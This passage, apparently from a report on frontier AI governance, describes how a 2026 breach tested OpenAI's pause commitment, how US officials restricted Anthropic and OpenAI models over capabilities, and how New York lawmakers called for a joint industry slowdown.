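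The breach also tested OpenAI's framework. Several outside experts thought one of the models might have reached the "critical" level, at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. By 29 July, OpenAI had not confirmed whether the model had reached that level. It said it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. These were sensible precautions, and OpenAI did pause, but outsiders still could not tell whether its written commitment had required the pause.

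By then the US government was intervening more directly than Karnofsky or Habryka had described in February. Anthropic had suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, Nolan reports. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided that its capabilities resembled those behind the earlier restrictions. Officials were restricting models based on their capabilities, as the designers of if-then commitments had wanted, but with few rules and little transparency, even though the companies had spent three years writing thresholds that could have made such decisions more predictable.

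On 4 September 2026, the lead lawmakers behind three binding state laws on frontier AI also called for a slowdown. In a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), they wrote that coordinated efforts to pace AI development were "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe". They asked all frontier laboratories for another voluntary commitment, this time a joint one. The laboratories would agree immediately on a framework for pacing development, and keep working together until progress on safety had clearly overtaken the race to build more capable systems.
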